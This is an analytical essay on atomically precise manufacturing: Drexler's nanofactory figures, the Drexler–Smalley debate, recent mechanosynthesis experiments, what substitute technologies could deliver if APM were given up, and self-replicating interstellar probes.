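The factory would take in a solution of small organic molecules and turn out objects weighing about a kilogram. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the steps. Sorting devices pick out the right molecules and orient them. Other machines then press each molecule against a chosen spot on the object under construction, where it reacts and bonds. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid, so a chemist has to find ingredients that react only in the right place, whereas the factory would bring each molecule into contact only with its target.

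Simple repetitive machines, which Drexler calls mills, make standard blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimeter across. Programmable arms join the blocks into larger parts, and bigger arms join those. The factory has ten stages. If each stage joins a thousand pieces into one, the result is ten times as long in every direction as each piece, so ten stages are enough to get from the width of an atom to the length of a car.

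Heat makes this difficult. Everything at room temperature vibrates, and an arm that shakes too far will put its molecule in the wrong place. The typical size of the shaking depends on how stiff the machine is:

typical displacement = √(Boltzmann's constant × temperature ÷ stiffness)

According to *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013), a part ten nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) across would typically shake by 0.002 nanometers, just over a hundredth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A whole arm would shake more because the flexing of its parts adds up, so Drexler designed the arms to be short and thick to keep them stiff. Because displacements follow a bell curve, a displacement of eight times the typical size in any one direction would happen only about once in 10¹⁵ tries.

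Drexler and Pamlin put the error rate at less than one in 10¹⁵ assembly operations. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a product built one atom at a time could still have tens of billions of errors. The design therefore includes spare machinery and fault-tolerant parts, which it would need anyway because natural radiation would damage some components.

Small machines can process their own mass quickly because moving parts can travel at about the same speed whatever their size. An arm a millionth as long has a millionth as far to go, so it completes a million times as many movements each second. Each movement handles a piece in proportion to the arm, which gives a simple rule:

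share of its own mass that a machine handles per second ∝ speed ÷ length

The last stages of the complete factory use machines of ordinary size, so it would not be a million times as productive as an ordinary factory. Drexler and Pamlin expect it to be as productive per kilogram as the final assembly line of a conventional factory. But it would also do all the earlier work, starting from raw molecules, with hardly any extra machinery. If every stage has to pass on the same mass per second, a stage that processes its own mass in material a million times as fast needs only a millionth as much equipment.

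Freitas and Merkle put the factory's mass at about a kilogram and its output at about a kilogram an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could build another factory in about an hour. Drexler more cautiously estimates that the number of factories could double in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. At that rate, one factory would become a million tons of factories in three and a half days, if there were enough materials, power and cooling. The machinery would then cost little more than the things it makes.

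### What Drexler calculated

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, lists Drexler's main figures in its investigation of the technology. Products made this way could have a tensile strength of more than 50 billion pascals, roughly 25 times that of strong steel. Computers could carry out 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. Motors and generators could handle more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic meter, or a million watts per cubic millimeter.

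The figures can't always be combined. A cubic centimeter of those motors would handle a billion watts, but Drexler's cooling system would remove only 100,000 watts from that volume. The motors could run continuously at full power only if they lost less than a ten-thousandth of the energy as heat.

The computing figure matters most for the distant future. Bostrom's largest total, 10⁵² lives, relied on Bradbury's estimate of how much computing a star could power, which works out to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per watt. Drexler's computers would be about four times as efficient, if one instruction counts as one operation. They could run an emulated mind on about 10 watts, half of what a human brain uses. To be this efficient, they would have to avoid erasing information in most of their steps, unlike ordinary computers. Erasing a single bit at room temperature must release about 3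 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, while Drexler's logic gates would give off less than 10⁻²¹ joules each time they switch.

Drexler and Pamlin also describe uses that would matter much sooner. Solar cells could approach the theoretical limit of about 68 percent efficiency, and cheap solar power could make fuel without adding carbon to the air. Manufacturers could replace many scarce metals with common elements such as carbon, silicon and aluminum, and extract the rest from waste. One gram of platinum, held in place inside a machine so that none escaped, could help make about 10 million tons of chemicals a year. Drexler and Pamlin also hope for medical devices that destroy viruses, bacteria and cancer cells without poisoning the patient.

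All of these figures are calculated, and nobody has demonstrated any of them. Drexler and Pamlin present the performance figures as lower bounds that better designs might exceed. They consider only machines that well-understood physics can describe, assume modest performance from each part, and work out what the whole system could do. But the bounds apply only if somebody can make the parts, and Drexler and Pamlin acknowledge that present methods cannot.

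Living cells demonstrate the basic principle. The ribosome holds reactive molecules in position, follows a program and builds products with every atom in place at room temperature. But it makes only proteins, and it works in water.

The doubling time, the most striking figure, has little effect on how much would be lost by giving up the technology forever, because slower methods could build the same industry later. Permanently worse computers or materials would be a far greater loss.

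### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

The best-known critic of the proposal was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for helping to discover a new form of carbon. He wrote in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that to control a reaction, a machine would need several fingers to hold all the surrounding atoms. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they were holding.

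Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three more letters that December, along with an introduction by Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler denied that the machines needed fingers. He said they would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbors.

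Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water. Life has never made silicon crystals or steel, and a machine limited to the chemistry of life could not build a laser or a computer memory. If Drexler meant an enzyme that worked without water, Smalley wrote, it depended on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

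Drexler replied that the factory would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors from gases, without water. Controlling the position of each molecule would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the molecules that might cause them would never touch. If two molecules still gave the wrong product, an engineer could change the angle, the tool or the neighboring atoms, or choose a different product.

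In his last letter, Smalley compared mechanosynthesis to trying to make two people fall in love by pushing them together. The molecules would react, but usually not as the designer wanted. He expected the list of reliable reactions to be "a very, very short list". He also repeated that any precise tool would need to work in a liquid.

Smalley's claim about liquids was the weaker part of his case. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in June 2004 that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but none who would endorse the argument about water. Smalley's claim that only a short list of reactions would work was a better objection, because calculations alone couldn't settle how many would.

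The US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 at Congress's request and did not settle it either. By Open Philanthropy's account, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them to predict what future factories could do. It thought the eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments.

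Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and reported finding no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy notes that the Royal Society report's few pages on the subject seem to be about the older idea of mobile assemblers. Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed had narrower doubts. Philip Moriarty thought the method would work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones doubted that engineers could get from Drexler's preferred starting point, soft machines made of biological molecules, to the hard machines in *Nanosystems*.

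### Placing atoms in the laboratory

The experiments that the committee wanted have now begun. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company owned by the Canadian Bank Note Company, has built small structures by mechanosynthesis. Freitas and Merkle, who have advocated the idea for decades, have co-authored papers with its researchers, and the Canadian government has helped fund the work.

The company uses a scanning tunneling microscope, which maps a surface by measuring a tiny electric current between the surface and a probe. Scientists have moved atoms with such microscopes since 1990, but they usually don't know exactly how the atoms at the probe's tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that reverses the usual setup. The probe is broad and flat, and tall molecules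 standing on the surface below it act as the sharp tips. Each molecule produces an image of the probe, and the researchers build on the probe itself.

The molecule has three legs, a rigid cage, and two carbon atoms at the top, capped by an iodine atom. The researchers use a voltage to knock off the iodine, which leaves a highly reactive carbon atom. They line it up with a chosen spot on the probe, set the voltage to zero, and bring the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometers. An energy barrier prevents the reaction at first, but it shrinks to nothing as the gap closes, so the reaction happens even near absolute zero. In the first test, Barrera and colleagues removed a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts.

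In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to add atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface to prepare a site, then placed a pair of carbon atoms there in 184 of 197 attempts. By repeating this, they made an X-shaped pattern of nine pairs. They also placed new pairs on top of earlier ones to form chains of four carbon atoms. Making two such chains side by side took four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, so the whole sequence should work about 70 percent of the time if the steps are independent.

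Results were much less predictable on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that the same tool added carbon in 107 of 197 attempts, while in many others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the tool, replacing a germanium atom with carbon and shortening the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 attempts at 77 degrees above.

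These results partly support both Smalley and Drexler. Smalley was right that pushing molecules together often gives the wrong reaction, as it did on bare silicon. But the researchers corrected this in the ways Drexler had suggested, by changing the tool and the neighboring atoms. They also formed bonds between carbon atoms in a vacuum, without water or other liquids. Only a few reactions have worked so far, including removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon.

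The experiments are still a very long way from the factory, as a comparison with Drexler's figures shows.

| | Drexler's factory (calculated) | CBN's experiments (demonstrated) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Room temperature | −269 °C, and −196 °C for removing silicon |
| Failures | Fewer than 1 in 10¹⁵ operations | 3 to 16 percent for adding carbon, none in 163 attempts for removing silicon |
| Speed | Over a million operations per second for each device | One operation at a time, with a new image after each approach |
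| Largest product | About a kilogram | A pattern of 18 carbon atoms |
| Tools | Machines reload them | Each molecule adds or removes material once |

The largest gap is in reliability. With a 93 percent success rate per step, a hundred-step sequence would finish without a mistake about once in a thousand tries. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent, so no experiment of this size could test a claim about one error in 10¹⁵. However, some mistakes can be repaired. Blue and colleagues have already removed stray silicon atoms with the same tool.

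Automation may help with speed. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. But nobody has yet made a working machine part by mechanosynthesis, let alone a machine that makes other machines. There is now good evidence that precise positioning can control chemistry, while the figures for strength, computing and output are still theoretical. The expected loss from giving up the technology is therefore smaller than those figures imply.

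### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Gray goo would require a free-living replicator, a machine that copies itself in the natural environment using only what it finds there. The nanofactory could not do this because it would need purified chemicals, power, cooling and a stream of instructions, and would stop if people withdrew any of them. Freitas and Merkle point out that no single machine inside it could copy itself, since each does one specialized job and only the whole factory could make all the parts for another factory.

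Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a researcher who studied the risks of nanotechnology, made the case in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004). According to Drexler's summary in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), the paper argues that systems that don't copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. A free-living replicator would have to carry equipment to find raw materials, collect energy, move around and store its own plans, none of which helps a factory make anything. Engineers would therefore have to add the dangerous abilities on purpose.

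In Merkle's broadcast architecture, which Kurzweil recommended to Joy, a central server would control even tiny assemblers. Kurzweil explains in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that the server would send the same instructions to trillions of assemblers at once. Each would have a simple computer but would not hold the full program for building the product or another assembler.

People could withhold parts as well as instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a scheme in which one tiny robotic arm assembles a second, the two assemble two more, and the number keeps doubling until the arms cover the available surfaces. The arms can't copy themselves without outside power, control signals, and parts made by ordinary chip-making methods.

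A ban on free-living replicators would therefore barely limit manufacturing on Earth. A ban on every machine that can copy itself would also cover nanofactories that build nanofactories. Even this broader ban might sacrifice little. Engineers could lower a factory's closure, the share of its own parts that it can make without outside supplies, by making one essential component elsewhere. New factories would then appear only as fast as people supplied that component. A civilization could instead give up atomically precise manufacturing but keep self-replicating machines, which could be large and made of ordinary parts.

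Giving up free-living replicators would not remove the danger from weapons. Open Philanthropy concluded that nanofactories would probably make it much easier to develop new weapons and to produce them quickly and cheaply, and it was especially concerned about drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Drexler and Phoenix both consider such risks more likely than gray goo and expect them to arrive first. Drexler has suggested factories that can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons, which would keep most of the civilian benefits. The case for giving up the whole technology therefore rests mainly on the danger of weapons, or on the chance that somebody will deliberately use a factory to build a free-living replicator.

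## Atomically precise manufacturing: what could take its place

Open Philanthropy ended its 2015 investigation of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) with ten open questions. The last was where APM would bring the largest benefits over technologies that already exist or are under development. How much we would lose by giving up APM depends on the answer.

A civilization can lose a use of APM in three ways. The use may come late, because the substitute takes longer to develop. It may come but stay less efficient for as long as the civilization lasts. Or it may never come. Over a very long future, a delay loses little value compared with the other two.

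A substitute is late only if it arrives after APM would have. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that APM might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. That investment never came. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, guessed that people had come about 10 percent of the way in 35 years. His median date for APM, or something equally powerful, was 2110, assuming it can work at all. These were rough guesses, but they suggest that many substitutes have decades to arrive first.

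### Cheap goods

Drexler expected nanofactories to make things for a dollar a kilogram or less. Steel already sells for about that, so most of the savings would be on complicated goods such as electronics. The best substitute for nanofactories is ordinary industry with robots and AI doing the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government data on what 398 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast such an economy could double. With today's production methods, it would take about a year if the economy reinvested everything. Binder thinks cheaper, shorter-lived machines and the best production methods of any era since 1947 would cut this to four to eight months.

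That is still far slower than Drexler's 2.8 hours. New factories also need power, and a power plant has to run for a while before it has produced as much energy as went into building it. Binder designed a solar farm for the fastest possible growth, with panels of thin plastic film that last a year instead of 25. With the factories that make the parts included, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month.

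This limit would also apply to nanotechnology. Binder expects that it would also need weeks to double its energy supply if it had to store power overnight and move it across the country. Doubling in several days might be possible if it did all its work beside the panels. Even if making the materials took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, Binder's panels and local wiring would need about ten hours to generate that much energy. Nanofactories could therefore double every 2.8 hours only while they had spare power to draw on, or if they could make much thinner panels.

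Suppose, though, that nanofactories could keep up that pace. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy people use now, and that capturing all the Sun's output would supply a billion times more than that. Growing that much takes about 41 doublings, which would take five days with nanofactories and 41 years in an economy that doubles once a year, if industry in space could grow as fast as industry on Earth. The difference is one part in 25 million of a billion-year future.

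The permanent loss would come from wasted energy. The best iron and aluminum plants use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and Binder's whole solar farm takes three to four times the minimum. If a civilization with perfect factories spent 1 percent of its energy on making things, one that needed four times as much would spend 4 percent, leaving 3 percent less for everything else.

The economy Binder describes relies on AI that can do human work. A civilization that had also given up such AI would grow more slowly, but this would also only be a delay.

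### Strong and light materials

The strongest carbon fiber on the market has a tensile strength of about 8 billion pascals, compared with the 50 billion that Drexler calculated for APM. In 2018, researchers at Tsinghua University in China measured more than 80 billion pascals in bundles of carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon one atom thick. The bundles were a few centimeters long, and the researchers had grown them from hot gas without any machine to place the atoms. Nobody can yet make such bundles in bulk, so people may have to wait for materials this strong, but they probably don't need APM to get them.

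Even if carbon fiber were the best material people ever had, they might lose little. Consider an artificial habitat in space that spins to imitate Earth's gravity. If the hull is light compared with what it holds, then:

mass of hull ÷ mass of contents ≈ density × gravity × radius ÷ stress in the hull

For a habitat with a radius of one kilometer, a carbon-fiber hull loaded to a tenth of its strength would weigh about 2 percent as much as the contents. A hull with the density of diamond and the strength Drexler gives would weigh 0.7 percent as much as the contents. The better material would let people build only 1 or 2 percent more habitats from the same mass.

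### Computing

Efficient computers matter far more, because their efficiency determines how many emulated minds a star can power. A 100-megawatt site full of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin machines, which went into full production in 2026, can do 1.4 × 10²¹ simple operations a second, or 1.4 × 10¹³ per joule.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum efficiency of conventional chips by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. Their limit is about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, roughly 340 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's site. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the current rate of improvement at roughly 40 percent a year, which would reach that limit in about 17 years if it continued.

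The table applies these figures to emulated minds, using Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind and the Sun's output of 4 × 10²⁶ watts.

| Computer | Operations per joule | Watts per mind | Minds per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 2026 machines | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 7,000 | 6 × 10²² |
| Bradbury's computers, which Bostrom assumed | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 40 | 10²⁵ |
| Best conventional chips (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 20 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
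| Drexler's computers, made with APM | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Landauer's limit (Davidson and colleagues) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003 | 10²⁹ |

Landauer's limit is the name for the minimum heat of erasing a bit, and Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures per operation.

If all operations were alike, the best conventional chips would be about half as efficient as Drexler's computers, and more efficient than the computers Bostrom assumed for his total of 10⁵² lives. But NVIDIA and Ho and colleagues count operations on four-bit numbers, while Drexler's instructions would probably handle longer ones. The size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 32-bit operation might use 64 times as much energy as a four-bit one. On that basis, conventional chips would be about 140 times less efficient than Drexler's computers. Four bits may be enough for brain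 emulation, since Ho and colleagues note that this fits existing estimates of the brain's precision.

Nobody knows how much computing a mind needs, and estimates differ by several powers of ten. This hardly affects the comparison between the two kinds of machine, because if a mind needs a hundred times less computing, the requirement falls by the same factor on both.

Another alternative is reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information as Drexler's would, and which engineers can build without APM. Science News' *Low power, high tech* reports that a test chip called Ice River, from the startup Vaire Computing, used about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same calculations. Vaire's goal is an AI chip nearly 4,000 times as efficient as a conventional one, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. A chip that much better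 than NVIDIA's would beat Drexler's figure, at least in four-bit operations, but Ice River's savings fall far short of that goal.

According to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for turning ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, conventional chips use about a million times Landauer's minimum energy each time they switch. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025) reports circuits that went below that minimum. They were made at the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, on a production run shared with other projects. A shift register only moves bits along a line, which is much simpler than running a mind, and refrigerating the superconductors takes additional energy. Still, the experiment is good evidence that very efficient computing doesn't depend on placing atoms one by one.

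### What a thousandfold gap would mean

Suppose that computers made without APM were permanently a thousand times less efficient than Drexler's. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Drexler's figure and NVIDIA's 2026 machines, so it amounts to assuming that chips have stopped improving. Each mind would need 10,000 watts instead of 10, and each star could power 4 × 10²² minds instead of 4 × 10²⁵.

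At first, a civilization could make up for this by using more stars. It would need a thousand stars to support as many minds as one star could with APM. If stars were evenly spread, it could find them within a region ten times as wide. The Milky Way alone, with its 10¹¹ stars, could support 4 × 10³³ minds at once, about 5 × 10²³ times the number of people alive today. Anyone who thinks a population of that size is enough has little reason to care about the inefficiency.

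But the supply of reachable stars is finite, about 10¹⁹ on Bostrom's assumptions, and a civilization that had settled them all could not find a thousand times more. It would support 4 × 10⁴¹ minds at once instead of 4 × 10⁴⁴. If value is measured by the number of lives, it would lose 99.9 percent of the possible value.

A thousandfold gap is probably too pessimistic. Giving up APM would lose half the possible minds if the best conventional chips were half as efficient as computers made with APM, and none if reversible chips matched those computers. However, Drexler's figure is not an upper limit, so the best computers made with APM might have a larger advantage. Even a lasting 1 percent difference in computing would outweigh all the delays in manufacturing.

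### Repairing the body

Some advocates of APM hope for tiny machines that would repair cells from the inside and reverse aging. Snodin's general reason to expect medical benefits is that the processes inside cells happen at the same scale as the machines. But biologists already have tools that work at that scale.

One possible substitute is designing new proteins. In 2025 a group including David Baker, a biochemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for protein design, reported that computer-designed proteins could protect mice from lethal snake toxins. Between 80 and 100 percent of the treated mice survived.

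Engineered cells can do more, because they move around the body and multiply. Doctors gave a single dose of modified immune cells to 97 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, after several other treatments had failed. In 2025 they reported that about a third had gone at least five years without the disease getting worse.

The same year, doctors in Philadelphia reported correcting a single wrong letter in the DNA of a baby's liver cells, using a treatment they had developed in about six months. They injected instructions for a gene-editing protein, and the baby's own ribosomes built the protein.

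None of these treatments reverses aging. Babies are some evidence that biological machinery could, since they start life young even though they grow from the cells of adults. Somewhere between generations, ordinary cells remove or avoid the damage of age. Doing the same for a whole adult body, with its scars and memories, is much harder and may take a very long time.

Conventional drug discovery is slow but steady. American regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year. At that pace, doctors would have half a million more drugs after 10,000 years, a period that is a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future. The delay would matter mainly to people who die before a cure arrives.

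### Scanning brains

Emulating a particular person would require a very detailed record of their brain's structure. Snodin suggests that advanced nanotechnology might make this possible by monitoring a brain at very high resolution. The existing alternative is to preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes.

In 2025 a large American project called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has over a million times that volume. If the volume scientists could map doubled every two years, they would reach a whole human brain in about 40 years. They might also need to identify the molecules at each connection, which electron microscopes mostly do not show.

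Slicing kills the brain, so it could never replace a gentler scan for people who want to be recorded while alive. But that limitation would make little difference to the number of future minds, because one successful emulation can be copied onto as many computers as can run it.

The serious risk is that no method except APM would ever record a brain in enough detail to emulate it. If we simply count lives, a civilization without emulated minds would lose nearly all the lives it could have had. So if there were a 1 percent chance that emulation required APM, giving up APM would lose about 1 percent of the expected total. Nobody has shown that emulation requires APM, but nobody has emulated a human brain without it either.

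### Compact factories for space

A factory that fits on a desk would be very useful on another planet because conventional industry is much bulkier to carry there. The parts Binder lists for a single aluminum smelting cell weigh about 200 tons, including the concrete underneath. The cell makes 810 tons of metal a year, or about four times its own mass. Drexler's factory would make its own mass in under three hours, or about 3,000 times its mass in a year. Building the solar farm also takes more than aluminum. Binder counts 36 processes, some of which need plants that make electronics.

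Settlers without APM would therefore have to carry more equipment or build up their industry in stages from a small starting set. Each trip would take more resources if they carried more, but how much they had brought would no longer matter once they had built a full industry. The loss would be permanent only if even the starting set were too heavy to send, which depends on how light a self-copying factory made of ordinary parts could be.

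Living things are by far the most compact factories known. Snodin notes that some bacteria can double in about ten minutes. A comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes "biorobots" that would multiply as quickly as fruit flies, which can double their biomass in one to three days. The biorobots would then merge into larger bodies that could build ordinary factories. Nobody has built one. Binder points out that algae, which double in hours, cannot generate electricity, carry power over long distances or form large, stable structures. Biology could perhaps start an industry this way, but the industry would still need metal and wires.

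### Whether biology already counts

Cells could also be a path to APM itself. Drexler's preferred starting point is a kind of 3D printer that is made of proteins or DNA and works in liquid. DNA is convenient because strands with the right sequences fold themselves into a chosen shape (DNA origami). According to Open Philanthropy, the printer would move in steps of about a nanometer. That is ten times too coarse for placing small molecules, because the parts would be too soft to hold still. Drexler would use the printer to build stiffer machines, and use those to build even stiffer ones.

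At some point on that path, a substitute for APM turns into APM, and where this happens depends on the wording of the ban. Snodin defines "core APM" as any system of atomically precise machines, each a few nanometers to about a hundred nanometers across, that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful and equally precise products. Ribosomes fit this definition, so in a sense biology already is atomically precise manufacturing. Taken literally, a ban on core APM would forbid using bacteria to make insulin and would rule out most of the medical substitutes for APM.

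"Complex APM" adds stiff parts, a vacuum, high speed and a chain of larger machines that assemble the pieces. A ban on it would not affect cells, designed proteins or DNA structures, and might also leave a lot of undiscovered technology available. Snodin guessed that if something as powerful as APM existed by 2040, there would be about an 80 percent chance that it did not look like complex APM. Chip-making could become one such alternative, since manufacturers spend tens of billions of dollars a year on making ever finer features, and the limit of that process is close to atomic precision.

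"Consequential APM" is complex APM that makes a wide range of excellent products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each machine producing its own mass every three days. Snodin gave it a 5 to 25 percent chance of being possible, against 20 to 70 percent for the wider family of technologies that could do as much. The expected loss from banning consequential APM is therefore at most a quarter of the loss if it were sure to work, even before counting substitutes. Banning the wider family would lose more, because something in it is more likely to work and because the ban would also cover the closest substitutes.

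People who want a ban have a reason to choose the wider version. Nearly all the dangers Snodin lists come from being able to make almost anything quickly and cheaply, and only gray goo requires the products to be tiny machines. Automated conventional industry that doubled every few months could also produce huge numbers of drones and other weapons. If people gave it up for the same reason, they would lose the best substitute for nanofactories, and the delay of a few decades in making cheap goods could become permanent.

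## Self-replicating probes: the plan to reach every galaxy

Whether people could settle the stars without atomically precise manufacturing (APM) depends on how light a self-copying factory made of ordinary parts could be. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, described a 443-ton starting set of machines that could land in another solar system and build a copy of the ship that brought it. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, used that design as the heaviest case in a plan to send self-replicating machines to every galaxy within reach.

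Armstrong and Sandberg ask whether known physics allows the plan, without predicting that anyone will carry it out. Their answer is mostly arithmetic based on two assumptions about the next few thousand years. The first is that people will learn to control whatever already happens in nature, which covers self-replicating machines and AI because living things copy themselves and brains think. The second is that people will be able to automate any task they can do.

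### A factory that builds its own ship

Freitas began with Project Daedalus, a British study of an uncrewed ship that would fly past a nearby star. His version would stop there, which takes far more fuel, so it would weigh 10.7 million tons at launch. It would cruise at 12 percent of the speed of light and land about 500 tons of equipment on a small moon of a giant planet. Robots would dig ore from the moon, while factories floating like hot-air balloons would collect fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere.

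The seed factory would be so small that it would need 390,000 years to finish the next ship, so it would first spend 500 years making more of itself. It would double about every 52 years until it weighed 346,000 tons. It could then build and fuel a ship in another 500 years. If it spent those 500 years growing instead, it could afterward produce three ships every two years.

Freitas meant this to show that such a probe is plausible, not to serve as a blueprint, and he assumed that space and manufacturing technology would improve about tenfold. Armstrong and Sandberg call the assumptions "extraordinarily conservative". That is generous, since the design needs compact fusion reactors and computers that can run an industry alone for a thousand years, and it is doubtful that such a small factory could make all its own parts. But the design does leave out nanotechnology, as Freitas and Merkle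 point out, and that is the technology that matters most here.

### The 30-gram replicator

Armstrong and Sandberg expect later engineers to build replicators much lighter than 500 tons, because living things that copy themselves can be far smaller. A bacterium that weighs less than a trillionth of a gram can do it. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and each can grow into an oak that uses sunlight to make more acorns. They allow 30 grams, including arms and AI, for a machine that could land on an asteroid, crawl into the sunlight and extract what it needs from rock. The instructions would add little mass, since DNA stores nearly 10²¹ bits in a gram.

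Nobody has designed such a machine, and the figure is a guess based on an analogy with an acorn. An acorn lands on soil and has air and water around it, but a machine on an asteroid would have no air or water around it. The 500-ton replicator is therefore the safer basis for judging what people could do.

The difference in weight matters less after landing than one might expect. A 500-ton replicator weighs 17 million times as much as a 30-gram one, but the smaller machine could reach 500 tons in 24 doublings. Both need to self-replicate, because a single machine of either size could do almost nothing with a galaxy.

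### Launching, slowing down and surviving the dust

The plan saves fuel by launching the probes from a fixed site with coilguns, which push objects along a track with magnets. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the energy would go into the probe's motion. This step needs no self-replication in principle, though it requires building hundreds of millions of probes or more.

To stop, each probe has to carry a rocket. How much it must weigh follows from a formula:

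speed lost ÷ speed of light = tanh(k × ln(launch mass ÷ landed mass))

Here tanh is a function that levels off at 1, and k measures how efficient the rocket is, with values of about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. To slow from half the speed of light to a stop, a fission rocket must start out weighing about a million times as much as its payload, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of roughly 35 tons.

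Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency as one of the plan's two weakest points. If a fission rocket turned only half as much of its fuel into energy as they assume, its weight under the formula would rise from 35 tons to nearly 10,000. Launching all the probes would still take less energy than the Sun puts out in a week.

The other weak point is dust. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain weighing little more than a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade, which is about as much as Armstrong and Sandberg think a sturdy probe could survive. They imagine it without a shield, folded up so tightly that it presents only a square centimeter to the dust ahead. Then:

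probes needed for one arrival = e^(distance × frontal area × dangerous grains per unit of volume)

For the farthest galaxies this comes to about 31 probes, which they round up to 40 to be sure that one arrives. But if each probe has a 1 in 31 chance of arriving, 40 launches would still miss about one in four of the most distant galaxies, and a smaller share of nearer ones. At 80 percent of the speed of light or less, two probes per galaxy would be enough.

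The number of probes needed depends exponentially on the amount of dust, so a small error in the dust estimate can change it enormously. Ten times as many dangerous grains would raise it from 31 to about 7 × 10¹⁴. Armstrong and Sandberg say this much dust would make it hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. By their formula, however, the slower probes would then need at most about a thousand launches per galaxy, which would take a few months of the Sun's energy output. More dust would limit how fast, and so how far, people could travel, but it would not necessarily confine them to our group of galaxies.

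Dust is also far denser inside galaxies than between them, so launching all the probes from the Sun may be impractical. They might have to start from a few staging points thousands of light years outside the Milky Way. Building an industry at each one would again require self-replication or a great deal of freight.

### Taking Mercury apart

The launchers would draw their power from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate mirrors and generators around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg would build it from material taken from Mercury. Half the planet's mass would be enough to surround the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with a layer of mirrors equivalent to half a millimeter of iron, which is thicker than the mirrors need to be.

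Mining a planet takes a huge amount of energy, but the mined material can be made into solar collectors that power more mining. The process starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, and a tenth of that power goes to launching material into space, at about nine million joules per kilogram. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and processing it and moving it into orbit takes five years. On these figures, the first square kilometer of panels would launch enough material in five years to make about 670 more square kilometers of collectors.

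Growing from one square kilometer to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the loop would complete them in 31 years and dismantle most of Mercury in the last four. They acknowledge difficulties, such as cooling the planet's core as the miners reach it, but the result hardly depends on the speed. An industry that doubled only every 52 years, like Freitas's, would still finish in about 2,900 years.

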